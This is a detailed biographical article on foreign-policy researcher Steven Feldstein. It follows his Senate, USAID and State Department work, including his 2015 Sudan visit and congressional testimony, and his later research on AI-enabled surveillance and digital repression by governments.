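# Steven Feldstein's career: from the Senate, USAID and the State Department to the Carnegie Endowment

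## Early posts, the Senate committee and USAID, 2000–2014

Steven Feldstein, who also publishes as Steve Feldstein, is an American lawyer and foreign-policy researcher. He studies how governments use digital technology to control their populations and how that technology changes war. Before becoming a researcher, he worked in the US government from 2004 to 2017, largely on foreign aid. On its page *Steve Feldstein*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists him as director and senior fellow of its Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program. He has written two books: *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), which won the 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order, and *Bytes and Bullets* (2026).

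The dates in the table come from Feldstein's curriculum vitae. The magazine World Politics Review gives the same years for his posts from 2011 to 2017.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | International Rescue Committee, Rwanda and Croatia | Princeton in Africa fellow |
| 2004–2005 | US Agency for International Development (USAID) | Presidential Management Fellow |
| 2005–2007 | State Department | Special assistant to the Under Secretary for Economic and Business Affairs |
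| 2007–2011 | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Counsel |
| 2011–2014 | USAID | Director, Office of Policy |
| 2014–2017 | State Department, Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor (DRL) | Deputy Assistant Secretary |
| 2017–2020 | Boise State University | Frank and Bethine Church Chair of Public Affairs; associate professor |
| 2020– | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Senior fellow; by 2026 also program director |

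Under U.S. Senate rules, the Foreign Relations Committee deals with treaties, the United Nations, the World Bank and foreign relations in general. USAID was the government's main foreign aid agency until the Trump administration closed it in 2025. An Assistant Secretary heads DRL, the State Department's human rights bureau, and each Deputy Assistant Secretary runs part of it. The Carnegie Endowment is a private policy research institute in Washington.

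### Education and first posts

Feldstein graduated from Princeton University in 2000 with a degree in politics. He then went to Kigali, Rwanda, six years after the genocide there, on a Princeton in Africa fellowship with the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian aid organization. In *Steve Feldstein*, a short profile for the development news site Devex, Meadvin (2010) credited him with an active role in Rwanda's reconstruction. Feldstein describes his role more modestly, as supporting grant management and program design. He then spent two months as lead writer of the organization's $6 million proposal for civil society work in Croatia.

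He studied law at Berkeley from 2001 to 2004. In his final year the *California Law Review* published his article on Henry Kissinger, national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. Feldstein used Kissinger as a test case for the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The case was hypothetical because the court can try only crimes committed after July 2002, a quarter of a century after Kissinger left office. The article is an early sign of an interest in holding officials, including American ones, to account for abuses. In the year it appeared, Feldstein went to work for the George W. Bush administration, which had renounced the Rome Statute in 2002.

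He entered the civil service through the Presidential Management Fellowship, which recruits people with new graduate degrees. He was not a political appointee, whom the administration in power chooses and who normally leaves with it. At USAID he first worked on joint projects with the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a separate aid agency that Congress had just created, and then handled policy initiatives, articles and speeches for USAID's head, Andrew Natsios. In 2005 he moved to the State Department to advise an Under Secretary on the United Nations, development and Afghanistan.

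The Under Secretary sat on a panel that then UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had assembled to make the UN's many agencies work together better. Its members included three serving prime ministers and two former presidents. Meadvin wrote that Feldstein "helped advise" this panel. In his CV, Feldstein describes managing negotiations and coordinating the Under Secretary's part in it for a year, which is the work of an aide to one member. The one bill that anyone has publicly linked to Feldstein addressed the same problem as the panel, too many agencies with overlapping jobs.

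### Counsel to the Foreign Relations Committee

As a committee counsel, Feldstein was a staff lawyer who handled a set of policy subjects for the chairman, first Joseph Biden and then, after Biden became vice president in January 2009, John Kerry. He lists his subjects as the foreign aid agencies and their budgets and programs, the United Nations and other international organizations, reform of the national security system, cybersecurity, and the management of the State Department. Meadvin's profile, written while Feldstein held the job, does not mention cybersecurity, the only digital subject on the list, and focuses on aid reform and on rebuilding Haiti after the earthquake of January 2010. Feldstein was also teaching a course called "Terrorism and the Constitution" at American University in his spare time.

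Meadvin named Feldstein as "one of a few principal staffers" for S. 1524, the Foreign Assistance Revitalization and Accountability Act. Kerry introduced the bill in July 2009 with Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the committee, and four other senators.

The bill's sponsors wanted to undo part of a 2006 reorganization, made while Feldstein was at the State Department. The Bush administration had created a Director of Foreign Assistance there, a post also held by the head of USAID, with a new office known as the F bureau. That office absorbed USAID's policy bureau and took control of the agency's budget. Under the 2006 arrangement, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote in its report on the bill, *Foreign Assistance Revitalization and Accountability Act of 2009* (2010), core functions would move to the State Department, but the head of USAID would keep control of them by holding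 both jobs. By 2010 a Deputy Secretary of State was overseeing the F bureau instead, so the head of USAID no longer controlled the functions the agency had lost.

S. 1524 would have restored USAID's bureau for policy and strategic planning, headed by an Assistant Administrator. A new office in the bureau, with $5 million for its first year, would have studied which programs worked. A separate council, independent of any single agency, would have evaluated aid across the whole government. The committee complained that existing evaluations measured outputs and neglected results. An agency that paid for schools, for example, would count the buildings instead of checking whether more girls enrolled or more people learned to read. The evaluators also often had ties to the people running the programs.

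The State Department asked the committee to wait until the department had finished its own review of diplomacy and development. The Center for Global Development's *Big Day in the Senate on Advancing Foreign Aid Reform* (2009), a think-tank post from the day after the vote, records that the senators considered the request and went ahead. They approved the bill 15 to 3. It then stalled. ProPublica's *S.1524*, an entry in a legislation database, dates the last major action to February 2, 2010, when the committee's report went to the printer. The Obama administration gave USAID a new policy bureau anyway, on its own authority. Feldstein had worked on the case for such a bureau while at the Senate, and in 2011 he went to run an office inside it.

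The public record of his Senate years is otherwise thin, partly because congressional staff seldom sign what they write. The report on S. 1524 went out in Kerry's name, and the only evidence linking Feldstein to the bill is a few lines by Meadvin, which Devex ran when it honored Feldstein as one of its "40 under 40" leaders in development. *Haiti at a Crossroads* (2010), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff report written after visits to camps, clinics and schools, warned that rebuilding had stalled five months after the earthquake because there was no workable plan and donors disagreed with one another. It urged quick elections and a larger role for Haitian civil society. Feldstein certainly worked on Haiti, but the report names only the committee's senators and its two staff directors, so whether he wrote any of it remains unknown.

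### Ending extreme poverty at USAID

Villarino's Devex article *Steven Feldstein is USAID's New Policy Director* reported that Feldstein would take over the Office of Policy, part of the Bureau of Policy, Planning and Learning, after more than four years with the Senate committee. This time he came to the agency as a political appointee. According to his CV, the only source for both figures, he oversaw 20 professional staff and completed ten agency-wide policies and strategies. The second figure is a count of outputs, a kind of measure the committee had found inadequate.

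His work on extreme poverty is better documented. In his State of the Union address on February 12, 2013, President Barack Obama called on the United States to join its allies in eradicating extreme poverty within two decades. Feldstein responded that week in a post for USAID, writing on behalf of its policy office, which had been studying what the goal would take. He argued that ending extreme poverty had become "a concrete possibility".

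Feldstein cited estimates that about 1.2 billion people lived on less than $1.25 a day, then the usual definition of extreme poverty, and projections for 2035 that ranged from 193 million to 660 million. The low figure assumed that poverty would keep falling at its current rate, which would bring the share of poor people down to about 3% of the world's population. Feldstein called this level a natural equilibrium and wrote that most leading economists would regard it as the "end" of extreme poverty. If progress slowed, above all in Africa, reaching 3% might take closer to 50 years. The policy office believed that with political attention and the right tools the world could get there in two decades, lifting a billion people out of poverty.

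Extreme poverty would therefore count as "eradicated" with nearly 200 million people still in it. That figure only loosely matched the other version of the target, 3% of the world's population, which was already a little over 200 million people in 2013.

The optimism rested on recent history. The number of extremely poor people rose until 1981, stayed roughly level until 1993, and then dropped from 1.91 billion to 1.29 billion in fifteen years, or by about 41 million a year. If it kept falling by that amount each year, it would be below 300 million by 2035. But if it fell by the same proportion each year, about 2.6%, more than 600 million people would still be poor in 2035, close to the pessimistic end of Feldstein's range. Meeting the goal therefore required the proportional rate of decline to keep rising. Feldstein warned that the decline might instead slow as the remaining poverty persisted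 in places where it was harder to reduce.

The most consequential part of the post concerned those harder places. India and China together had 618 million extremely poor people, 48% of the total, but most economists expected growth to lift nearly all of them out of extreme poverty. A rising share of the world's poorest people would then live in fragile states, countries struggling with conflict and instability, which are the hardest places for aid agencies to work. Feldstein's proposals were much vaguer than his diagnosis. He listed science and innovation, work with other donors and charities, private investment, and three existing presidential initiatives on food, health and climate, but named no new program or sum of money.

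One reader called Feldstein's post "largely rhetorical" and asked what USAID would invest in, and how much. Richard Tinsley, a retired professor of soil and crop sciences who had spent his career on agricultural aid, complained that the agency measured participation instead of income. He cited a coffee project in Ethiopia whose 21,900 members had, by his estimate, each gained perhaps five dollars. The post discussed growth and technology but did not mention democracy or human rights, and another reader, also writing about Ethiopia, objected that Americans seemed to think poor people could do without freedom.

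The goal spread through the agency during 2013, and so did doubts about it. Igoe (2013), in *Will USAID's extreme poverty agenda fall prey to 'initiative fatigue'?*, reported from a meeting of USAID's outside advisers that December, by which time the target date was 2030. The question at the meeting was whether the agenda was new or a repackaging of existing work. Foreign service officers had already written of "initiative fatigue" in a staff survey the year before. Alex Thier, who headed the policy bureau and so ranked above Feldstein, said that people in the building asked every day whether the agenda was new. He answered that the existing initiatives on health, food and electricity contributed to the goal, and that the agency now had to understand how and build on it, which largely concedes the point about repackaging but gives a reason for it.

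On January 29, 2014, USAID put the goal of ending extreme poverty into its mission statement. The old statement had listed activities, from reducing poverty and empowering women to building markets and responding to crises. The new one began, "We partner to end extreme poverty and promote resilient, democratic societies", and tied this work to American security and prosperity. Igoe (2014), in *USAID's new mission*, found the wording full of buzzwords and open to almost any reading, but thought the change mattered because it gave staff who had been juggling a list of programs a single purpose. He thought the test would be whether USAID's leaders used the statement to decide what the agency would not do.

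In IPS's *USAID Vows Inclusion in Fight Against Extreme Poverty* (2014), a news agency report, a USAID spokesperson did little to settle the doubt, describing the statement as being about "what we have always done" over the past 50 years. Thier made a better case for novelty that week by promising new ways of working in fragile states, where, by USAID's figures, 70% of extremely poor people already lived. That figure is hard to reconcile with Feldstein's post from a year earlier. If India and China had 48% of the world's extremely poor people, and neither counts as fragile, at most 52% could have lived in fragile states.

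Feldstein most likely managed a large part of the work on the mission statement, which had many authors and needed the approval of people above him. In his CV he takes credit for "establishing agency-wide mission statement to eliminate extreme poverty in a generation", though the statement itself doesn't contain the words "in a generation" or any other deadline. Writing a mission statement is the sort of job that falls to a policy office, and his post of February 2013 shows that he was making the agency's public case for the goal from the first week. However, neither Igoe nor IPS mentions him in connection with the statement. Both quote or name his superiors, and Igoe reports that USAID consulted more than 2,600 staff and partners on it.

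The new statement mentioned democratic societies alongside poverty, which his post had not done. Later in 2014, Feldstein left USAID for the State Department's human rights bureau, which sent him to Ethiopia, among other countries.

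## Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for human rights, 2014–2017

At DRL, Feldstein was responsible for human rights and democracy policy for Africa, international labor affairs, and international religious freedom. According to his CV, he managed three offices with 40 staff and a $10 million budget. He had twice the staff he had overseen at USAID, but the budget was small. In fiscal year 2014, the United States spent almost thirty times as much on humanitarian aid for Sudan alone. He worked mainly through travel, meetings with ministers and dissidents, and testimony to Congress.

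Tom Malinowski, not Feldstein, headed the bureau from 2014 to 2017, according to the State Department's official list, *Assistant Secretaries of State for Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor*. Two congressmen misdescribed Feldstein's job at hearings where he appeared. In 2015 Representative James McGovern introduced him as the bureau's "Deputy Assistant Director". In 2016 the presiding congressman gave his responsibility as "work in Africa on international labor affairs and international religious freedom", which merged three separate portfolios into one limited to Africa.

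A record of a 2015 trip to Sudan documents Feldstein's religious-freedom work. His labor work is harder to document, because neither of those hearings dealt with it and his CV lists no labor case. The CV does list a mission to Bangladesh but doesn't give its purpose. Since Bangladesh is outside Africa, the trip presumably concerned labor or religion, which were both pressing issues there. The United States had suspended trade benefits for Bangladesh in 2013 over workers' rights and factory safety, and Islamist militants were murdering secular writers and members of religious minorities.

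### The visit to Sudan, February 2015

Omar al-Bashir had ruled Sudan since a coup in 1989. His government had been fighting rebels in the western region of Darfur since 2003, and in the southern states of South Kordofan and Blue Nile, which diplomats called the Two Areas, since 2011. In 2014 the violence drove more than 450,000 people in Darfur from their homes. The International Criminal Court, which Feldstein had written about as a law student, had issued warrants for Bashir's arrest on charges of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States had kept broad sanctions on Sudan since 1997. Bashir was certain to win the election due in April 2015, which much of the opposition was boycotting.

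In January 2014 the government had announced a "National Dialogue" with its opponents on democratic reform, national identity and reconciliation. Thabo Mbeki, the former president of South Africa, was mediating peace talks for the African Union. US policy relied on both efforts, but neither had produced much.

Days before Feldstein arrived, the United States eased part of its sanctions on Sudan. Since 2010, Americans had been allowed to supply people there with free software and online services for personal communication, such as email, chat and blogging. From February 18, 2015, they could also supply paid software and services, and hardware such as smartphones and laptops. The Treasury Department copied the change from a license it had issued for Iran. In the Federal Register's *Sudanese Sanctions Regulations* (2015), it said it wanted to help the Sudanese people communicate, "including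 during a national dialogue".

Feldstein visited Sudan from February 22 to 26, according to the State Department's official summary, *DRL Deputy Assistant Secretary Feldstein's Trip to Sudan* (2015). He gave the starting date as February 21, perhaps counting his arrival, and said he was the first senior US human rights official to visit since 2011. Sudan's foreign ministry presented the trip as part of a continuing dialogue with Washington, after visits there by two senior Sudanese officials. A ministry spokesman added that Feldstein would now get first-hand information instead of relying on sources with a "hidden agenda", according to Sudan Tribune's *US diplomat in Sudan for talks on freedoms and human rights* (2015). Yasir Arman, secretary-general of the main rebel movement in the Two Areas, urged Feldstein not to let the government exploit the visit.

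He met officials from the ministries of foreign affairs and justice, the ministry that oversees religious affairs, the Humanitarian Aid Commission, and the National Intelligence and Security Services, the agency responsible for much of the repression he had come to discuss. Without officials present, he talked to activists, journalists, opposition politicians, women leaders and members of religious minorities. Human rights activists and others from civil society told him of church closures, forced evictions, burdensome registration rules, and laws against blasphemy and apostasy. He traveled to Blue Nile to meet displaced people, but a dust storm kept him out of Darfur.

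Feldstein's most specific request was that the government free three political prisoners, or at least let him see one of them. They were Farouq Abu Eissa, who led an opposition alliance; Amin Mekki Madani, a human rights lawyer; and Farah Alagar. The government refused, and he met their families and lawyers instead. Sudan dropped its case against Abu Eissa and Madani that April and released them, though there is no evidence that Feldstein's request led to their release.

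Feldstein objected that the Sudanese authorities had confiscated at least 15 newspaper print runs shortly before his visit. He also asked the government to let the United Nations investigate Tabit, a town in Darfur where soldiers had reportedly carried out a mass rape over 36 hours beginning on October 30, 2014. Human Rights Watch had collected the names of 221 women and girls who were allegedly raped. At a press conference on his last day, he called for a ceasefire and said he hoped the new technology rules would promote freedom of expression (Sudan Tribune, *US diplomat calls for political freedoms in Sudan*, 2015). Sudanese children had given him a letter asking the United States to lift the remaining sanctions, which they blamed for medicine shortages.

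### Testimony to the Lantos Commission

On March 4 Feldstein reported on the trip to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot write laws. His account, transcribed in the commission's *Human Rights Violations in Sudan* (2015), was bleaker than the one the State Department had published. He said the government was still deliberately bombing civilians. While preparing for the trip, he had heard a military plane during a Skype call with Ryan Boyette, who ran a network of local reporters in the war zone. Boyette later told him that the plane had dropped six bombs on a town on market day.

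Feldstein called Sudan a "security state" whose agents had watched him and the people he met, using the old method of following visitors in person. He still thought it was a mistake to treat the government as a single bloc. He believed some officials were pragmatic or even interested in reform, but that security hardliners had at least as much influence. A policy of talking to Khartoum depended on this judgment, but he gave no names or examples to support it, perhaps because naming such officials in public would have endangered them.

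He said that the United States had "limited leverage" but that sanctions were a "huge thorn in the side of the government". Sudanese officials had asked him bluntly whether making hard choices would bring sanctions relief, and he told them that nothing would change until conditions in Sudan did. He also said that a two-week-old rule easing technology sanctions "has had and will have a powerful effect", but he offered no evidence of any effect.

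McGovern, one of the commission's two chairmen, was skeptical. This was the commission's fifth hearing on Sudan since 2008, and the violence was getting worse. He asked how anyone would know whether the visit had done any good, and how long Washington would wait before deciding that its approach had failed. Feldstein agreed that things were "not better and potentially deteriorating even further" but gave no deadline or benchmark. He denied that the trip had helped the regime look respectable, noting that the first headline about it in Sudan was that the authorities had barred him from seeing the three prisoners.

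The other chairman, Joseph Pitts, asked how Sudan's government had responded to the proposal that it declare a unilateral ceasefire. Feldstein said he had received neither a yes nor a no. When Pitts asked what would increase the pressure, Feldstein recommended keeping the existing sanctions in place and drawing public attention, because officials in Khartoum had repeatedly quoted American activists to him. He doubted that new sanctions would help end the killing.

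John Prendergast, one of the activists whom those officials had quoted, disagreed when he testified later in the hearing. He had drafted the original sanctions order while working in the Clinton White House, and he told the commission that almost nobody was enforcing it and that companies under sanctions simply changed their names. He wanted the government to go after Sudan's gold exports and the banks that moved its money. He also wanted Congress to extend to Sudan an order already applied to Iran, which targeted people who supply governments with technology for human rights abuses. Khartoum, he said, was seeking "high-tech tools to spy on its own people". Prendergast argued that the United States had not built up enough pressure to make talks worth holding, though he did not object to talks themselves. This argument addressed Feldstein's point about limited leverage more directly than McGovern's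 request for deadlines did.

### Was support for the National Dialogue disingenuous?

Eric Reeves, a professor at Smith College who had written about Sudan for years, made the harshest attack on the visit. In *Democratization and Sudan*, Reeves (2015) objected to the statement in the State Department's summary that Feldstein had "reiterated U.S. support for an inclusive and comprehensive National Dialogue", calling it "preposterous optimism". He quoted leaked minutes, which he defended as authentic, of a July 2014 meeting at which the defense minister described the dialogue as "just a maneuver to provide us with political cover" for continuing the war. Reeves argued that by using the regime's own phrase, Feldstein was crediting it with good faith and signaling that the United States would accept Bashir's re-election.

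In a shorter article, *Sudan, the Obama Administration, and the Costs of Rapprochement*, Reeves (2015) added a motive: American intelligence agencies wanted Khartoum's information about terrorist groups. On his account, the human rights language disguised an exchange. Tom Andrews, a former congressman who led United to End Genocide, had made a milder version of this complaint at the March hearing, where he listed Feldstein's trip, the eased sanctions and the recent Sudanese visits to Washington as apparent steps toward normal relations.

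Reeves's reading of the sentence does not hold up well. "Inclusive and comprehensive" described the dialogue Washington wanted, and the same press summary called on the government to create the conditions for it. Feldstein had been even clearer at the commission's March 4 hearing, where he said that the government was pressing ahead with an election "instead of" organizing such a dialogue, and that elections held under those conditions "carry little weight and even less legitimacy". Reeves had submitted a written statement to that hearing, but two weeks later he based his argument on the press summary and did not mention Feldstein's remarks.

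His prediction about the election was also wrong. On April 9 the United States, Britain and Norway, which coordinated their policy on Sudan, expressed "great disappointment that a genuine National Dialogue has not begun" (UK government, *Troika statement on National Dialogue and elections in Sudan*, 2015). After the vote they said the outcome "cannot be considered a credible expression of the will of the Sudanese people" (UK government, *Troika statement on elections in Sudan*, 2015). The Sudanese government summoned their ambassadors in response, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan summons troika envoys over criticism of elections* (2015).

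Reeves made a stronger case about consequences. Feldstein had asked the Sudanese government to investigate air attacks on civilians and punish those responsible. But only the government had an air force, so he was asking commanders to investigate their own orders. In June 2014 the American ambassador to the United Nations had condemned the bombing of hospitals "in the strongest possible terms". Four days later Sudanese planes bombed a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders, and they bombed it again in January 2015. Stronger words from Feldstein probably wouldn't have stopped the bombing either.

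The two men also disagreed about technology. Feldstein expected phones and software to help people speak freely. Reeves replied that a government able to seize newspapers could restrict the internet too. Sudan's government had shut off access entirely during the protests of September 2013, he wrote, and its ability to intercept communications had grown since. He overstated his case by calling the free-expression argument "nonsense", since a shutdown lasts days and people can use a phone all year. But he recognized that the same networks are also useful to the state, which Feldstein left out of his testimony.

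The suspicion about motives looks more justified in hindsight. In January 2017, a week before leaving office, President Obama suspended most of the trade sanctions. His order credited Sudan with reducing its military offensives, improving access for aid workers, and cooperating on regional conflicts and terrorism. It did not mention political prisoners, the press or democratic reform. Feldstein had told his hosts in 2015 that any change in policy would require real improvement on human rights and democracy, but the policy changed without real improvement on democracy. This doesn't show that he was insincere, because he was describing the policy at the time, and a Deputy Assistant Secretary does not decide when a president lifts sanctions.

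As far as the record shows, Feldstein never answered Reeves in public. On March 17, the day Reeves's essay appeared, Feldstein discussed the trip at a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council's *The State of Human Rights and Democracy in Sudan* describes the event, which was off the record. Reeves had sent the State Department questions about its view of the dialogue and learned only that an official had forwarded them to Feldstein and Donald Booth, the special envoy for Sudan. Reeves had received no reply by April 10.

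### The 2016 hearing on democracy in Africa

Fourteen months later Feldstein testified to a House subcommittee about presidents across Africa who were changing constitutions or delaying elections to stay in power. At least sixteen African countries had national elections in 2016, and the administration wanted $168 million more for democracy programs on the continent than it had spent in 2015. The transcript is the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Democracy Support Strategies in Africa* (2016).

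Feldstein gave the most detail on Uganda, where President Yoweri Museveni had won another term in February. The government had harassed and arrested opposition supporters before the vote, and on election day the authorities "blocked social media and limited communications". Afterward, security forces kept the opposition candidate, Kizza Besigye, under house arrest for 42 days. They arrested him again the day before Museveni's inauguration in May, and he reportedly faced a treason charge, in part for demanding an international audit of the result. The government had also banned live coverage of opposition protests and proposed a law that would give it outright power to control communications.

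The social media shutdown is the clearest example in either hearing of what Feldstein later studied as digital repression, a government's use of digital technology to watch, coerce or manipulate people to deter opposition. He mentioned it in half a sentence, as one abuse among many. The remark at the hearing closest to his later research came from Thomas Staal of USAID, who told the subcommittee that African leaders were "sharing worst practices including using surveillance technologies". Feldstein also spoke of governments copying one another, but his examples were laws restricting charities and activist groups, and the evasion of term limits. He added that good practice could spread in the same way, citing Senegal's advice to its neighbors on building political institutions.

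Feldstein's hopeful example was Burkina Faso, which he had just visited. In 2014 Le Balai Citoyen ("the Citizen's Broom"), a protest movement led by musicians, had helped bring down a president who had ruled for 27 years and was trying to stay longer. The country then held what Feldstein called its first democratic election since 1978. He presented the case as a warning to other presidents about the possible consequences of overreach.

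In Rwanda, President Paul Kagame had promised to respect term limits but then decided to run for a third term. Feldstein said the United States was "deeply disappointed". He told the subcommittee that Kagame had announced his decision and then held a quick referendum to secure it. In fact, voters approved the constitutional change in December 2015, before Kagame announced at New Year that he would run.

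In Burundi, President Pierre Nkurunziza had taken a third term in 2015, violating the peace agreement that had helped end the country's civil war. The violence that followed had killed hundreds of people, driven more than 260,000 abroad and undone ten years of recovery. Feldstein feared a similar outcome in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a far larger country, where the constitution required Joseph Kabila to step down at the end of 2016. Kabila was instead delaying the election, a tactic the Congolese called *glissement*, or slippage, while his security forces arrested opponents and attacked peaceful protesters.

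Feldstein said that the United States was ready to impose sanctions on individual officials in Congo responsible for abuses or violence. It began imposing them about five weeks later, first on the police chief of Kinshasa, the capital. President Kabila still stayed in office past the end of his term, and Congo did not hold elections until December 2018.

Feldstein made no such threat against Uganda or Rwanda. Representative Dan Donovan, who was presiding, asked how US policy could be consistent if it punished less strategic countries and spared important ones for the same behavior. Ambassador Bruce Wharton of the State Department's Africa bureau answered that Uganda, Rwanda and Ethiopia were important security partners, and argued that these ties gave American diplomats opportunities to raise human rights. He conceded that it was a "difficult balance". Judging by the evidence Feldstein had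 just presented, those opportunities had achieved little in Uganda or Rwanda.

Donovan asked Feldstein whether election observers were still worth sending. He answered that they showed governments the world was watching and could help to prevent violence, as he believed they had in Nigeria in 2015. Because they were also expensive, he would reserve them for elections where the opposition had some chance of winning and there was a risk of trouble. Karen Bass, the senior Democrat, asked why some elections, such as Namibia's, went well. Feldstein named several more successes but did not really explain them. He admitted that people who work on human rights tend to look for problems and direct their attention and money to them.

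Curt Clawson, a Florida Republican who had done business in Africa, doubted that election aid worked at all. He said he could see what money for medicine achieved, but that in the 1990s the United States had spent heavily on democracy in parts of Africa that were no better off, and that it had sometimes propped up crooks. Wharton replied that Africa had two democratic governments when he joined the Foreign Service in 1985 and now had perhaps 25 or 30.

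Feldstein argued for good elections and better government on grounds of cost, calling them "an ounce of prevention". Well-governed countries can feed their people and cope with disasters, he said, while badly governed ones fall into famine and war. By then the outside world has "little choice but to act", and refugee relief and peacekeeping cost billions of dollars.

This is a reasonable case for preventing crises, but it assumes that election aid produces better government, and Clawson had asked whether it does. South Sudan, one of Feldstein's own examples, is evidence against that assumption. Foreign governments had paid for much of the referendum that made it independent in 2011, and civil war began there less than three years later. Clawson said he agreed with all of Feldstein's argument and hoped that "we get it right".

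### Departure

Feldstein left the State Department in 2017, when Donald Trump succeeded Barack Obama. The change of administration is probably why he left, since Princeton in Africa, the program that had first sent him to Rwanda, describes him as an Obama appointee, but his CV gives only the year of his departure. He moved to Boise State University in Idaho and later said that his time at DRL had turned him toward technology.

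## Boise State University and the turn to technology, 2017–2020

In July 2017 Boise State University appointed Feldstein to its Frank and Bethine Church Chair of Public Affairs, an endowed post named after an Idaho senator and his wife.

### The Church chair

Frank Church, a Democrat, served in the Senate from 1957 to 1981 and in his last years there chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, where Feldstein later worked. He is best known for leading an inquiry into American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 that "upended Washington", according to Boise State Public Radio's *A new look at the legacy of Idaho Senator Frank Church* (2023). His investigating committee showed that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, that the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King Jr., and that the National Security Agency had collected Americans' telegrams for decades. Church warned that a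 government could turn surveillance technology on its own people. The committee also examined covert action in Chile, in which Henry Kissinger, the subject of Feldstein's law school article, had played a leading role.

The chair existed long before the university could afford a full-time professor to fill it. Boise State University's *Support the Frank Church Institute* dates it to 1982. About fifteen years later, The Spokesman-Review's *Bsu Gets Endowed Chair* reported that more than 1,000 donors had given $610,000 and that the university wanted another $1 million to hire someone. In the meantime, income from the endowment paid for an annual conference on foreign policy and the environment.

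When Boise State University announced Feldstein's appointment, it said he would also teach in the new global studies program. Its description of the job did not mention technology. He was also a nonresident fellow at Carnegie, an outside contributor whose main employer was the university.

Sources give different dates for Feldstein's departure from Boise State University. *Martin named Frank and Bethine Church Endowed Chair of Public Affairs*, the university's 2022 announcement of his successor, gives 2019, while his CV gives 2020. A biography filed for a May 2020 hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, still lists him as holding the chair. The biography dates from the time in question, so it deserves more weight than the 2022 announcement. He may have stopped teaching in 2019 and kept the title until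 the academic year ended, but no source confirms this.

### Why he turned to technology

Feldstein explained his turn to technology in *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders* (Hendrix, 2026), a podcast interview about his second book. On repeated trips to Africa as a Deputy Assistant Secretary, he had seen security forces commit abuses and governments suppress dissent and try to steal elections. He had also noticed that "technology more and more was manifesting as a tool of internal repression". He said this got him started on the subject of his first book.

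His testimony to Congress from those years shows little of this. He mentioned Uganda's social media block only in passing, although the Daily Monitor's *US slams polls, tells govt to free Besigye* reports that a State Department spokesman had already criticized it. The warnings about surveillance technology at his two hearings came from other witnesses.

However, an official's testimony doesn't include everything he noticed. Feldstein's CV lists a mission to Ethiopia, and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had been publishing evidence since 2013 that the Ethiopian government used foreign spyware against its critics. An American human rights official working on Ethiopia had good reason to know about that. Most likely, he encountered the problem in office but focused on it only after he left.

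Feldstein's focus shifted to technology over about two years. In 2017 he advised InterAction, an alliance of aid groups, on protecting civilians, and helped to draft legislation. Just Security, a law and policy site, lists a July 2018 article by Feldstein and David Sullivan on protecting civilians in cyberspace. *Boise State Installs Andrus, Church Endowed Chairs*, Gauss's undated report on the ceremony for the new chairs, put technology third among Feldstein's interests, after foreign policy and counterterrorism. By September 2019 his Carnegie biography put it first.

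### How AI could help repressive governments

Two publications in 2019 established his reputation. The *Journal of Democracy* published the first, *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, in January. Carnegie lists it under its subtitle, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*.

Feldstein opened with three examples. A Malaysian security force had arranged for the Chinese company Yitu to equip its officers with body cameras that could check faces against a central database. Singapore planned to test facial recognition cameras on lampposts, aiming eventually to install them on every one. CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up that also supplied the police in Xinjiang, had reportedly agreed to provide facial recognition to Zimbabwe's security services and build a national image database there.

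He argued that such systems were changing the relationship between citizens and the state and speeding up a worldwide revival of authoritarian rule. Human agents have "limited reserves of time and attention", while a computer can compare every face on a video feed with a database or search all of social media for signs of opposition. He singled out AI because it made other tools, such as biometrics, more powerful, and because policymakers had barely considered how governments might use it for repression.

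In his second publication that year, Feldstein also wrote that citizens who cannot tell whether a machine is reading their messages may censor themselves, so a government can frighten them without violence. He added that automation makes a ruler less dependent on security forces, which might otherwise seize power.

Feldstein's boldest claim in the January article was that China was "driving the proliferation of AI technology to authoritarian and illiberal regimes" as a key part of its geopolitical strategy. The Malaysian and Zimbabwean deals illustrated the claim but could not establish a worldwide pattern. Eight months later, he had data on most of the world's countries that complicated his claim about China.

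### The AI surveillance index

For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a Carnegie working paper, Feldstein looked for evidence of AI surveillance in 176 countries. The term covers monitoring that uses AI to identify or track people or to flag behavior. He counted three kinds:

- Safe cities, which connect cameras and sensors across a city to help the police.
- Facial recognition, which matches images of people against a database.
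- Smart policing, which searches data such as arrest records and social media posts to find suspects or predict crimes.

He left out technologies such as cloud computing, which surveillance systems need but which have many other uses.

One full-time researcher, with volunteer help, reviewed news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public material, mostly from 2017 to 2019. Major newspapers ranked as the most reliable sources, followed by national media. Blogs and similar material counted only if several other sources agreed. The index recorded whether each kind of surveillance was present in a country. Feldstein did not score how much surveillance a government carried out, because there was so little information that any score would have introduced the researcher's own bias.

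Feldstein found at least 75 countries using AI surveillance in 2019, or 43% of those he examined. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies supplied 32, led by IBM with 11. Japan's NEC was the largest non-Chinese supplier, with 14.

Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of liberal democracies, compared with 37% of the most closed autocracies, and concluded that a country's type of government was a poor predictor of whether it would adopt the technology. Military spending was a better predictor, as 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders used AI surveillance. The gap between democracies and autocracies may partly exist because public contracts and a free press make surveillance systems easier to find in open countries. Feldstein acknowledged that governments hide their surveillance capabilities, but he did not adjust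 the percentages to account for this.

He was now more cautious about China. He saw "some truth" in the idea that Beijing was exporting repressive technology to like-minded governments, but found that Chinese companies sold to democracies as much as to autocracies, while Western companies sold to repressive governments. Saudi Arabia was buying from Huawei, Britain's BAE and NEC. In Thailand, where he had done interviews that May, an official told him that China did not offer AI and that Thais had to ask for it. The clearest evidence of a Chinese government role was the cheap loans that helped countries such as Uganda and Laos buy systems they might not otherwise have obtained.

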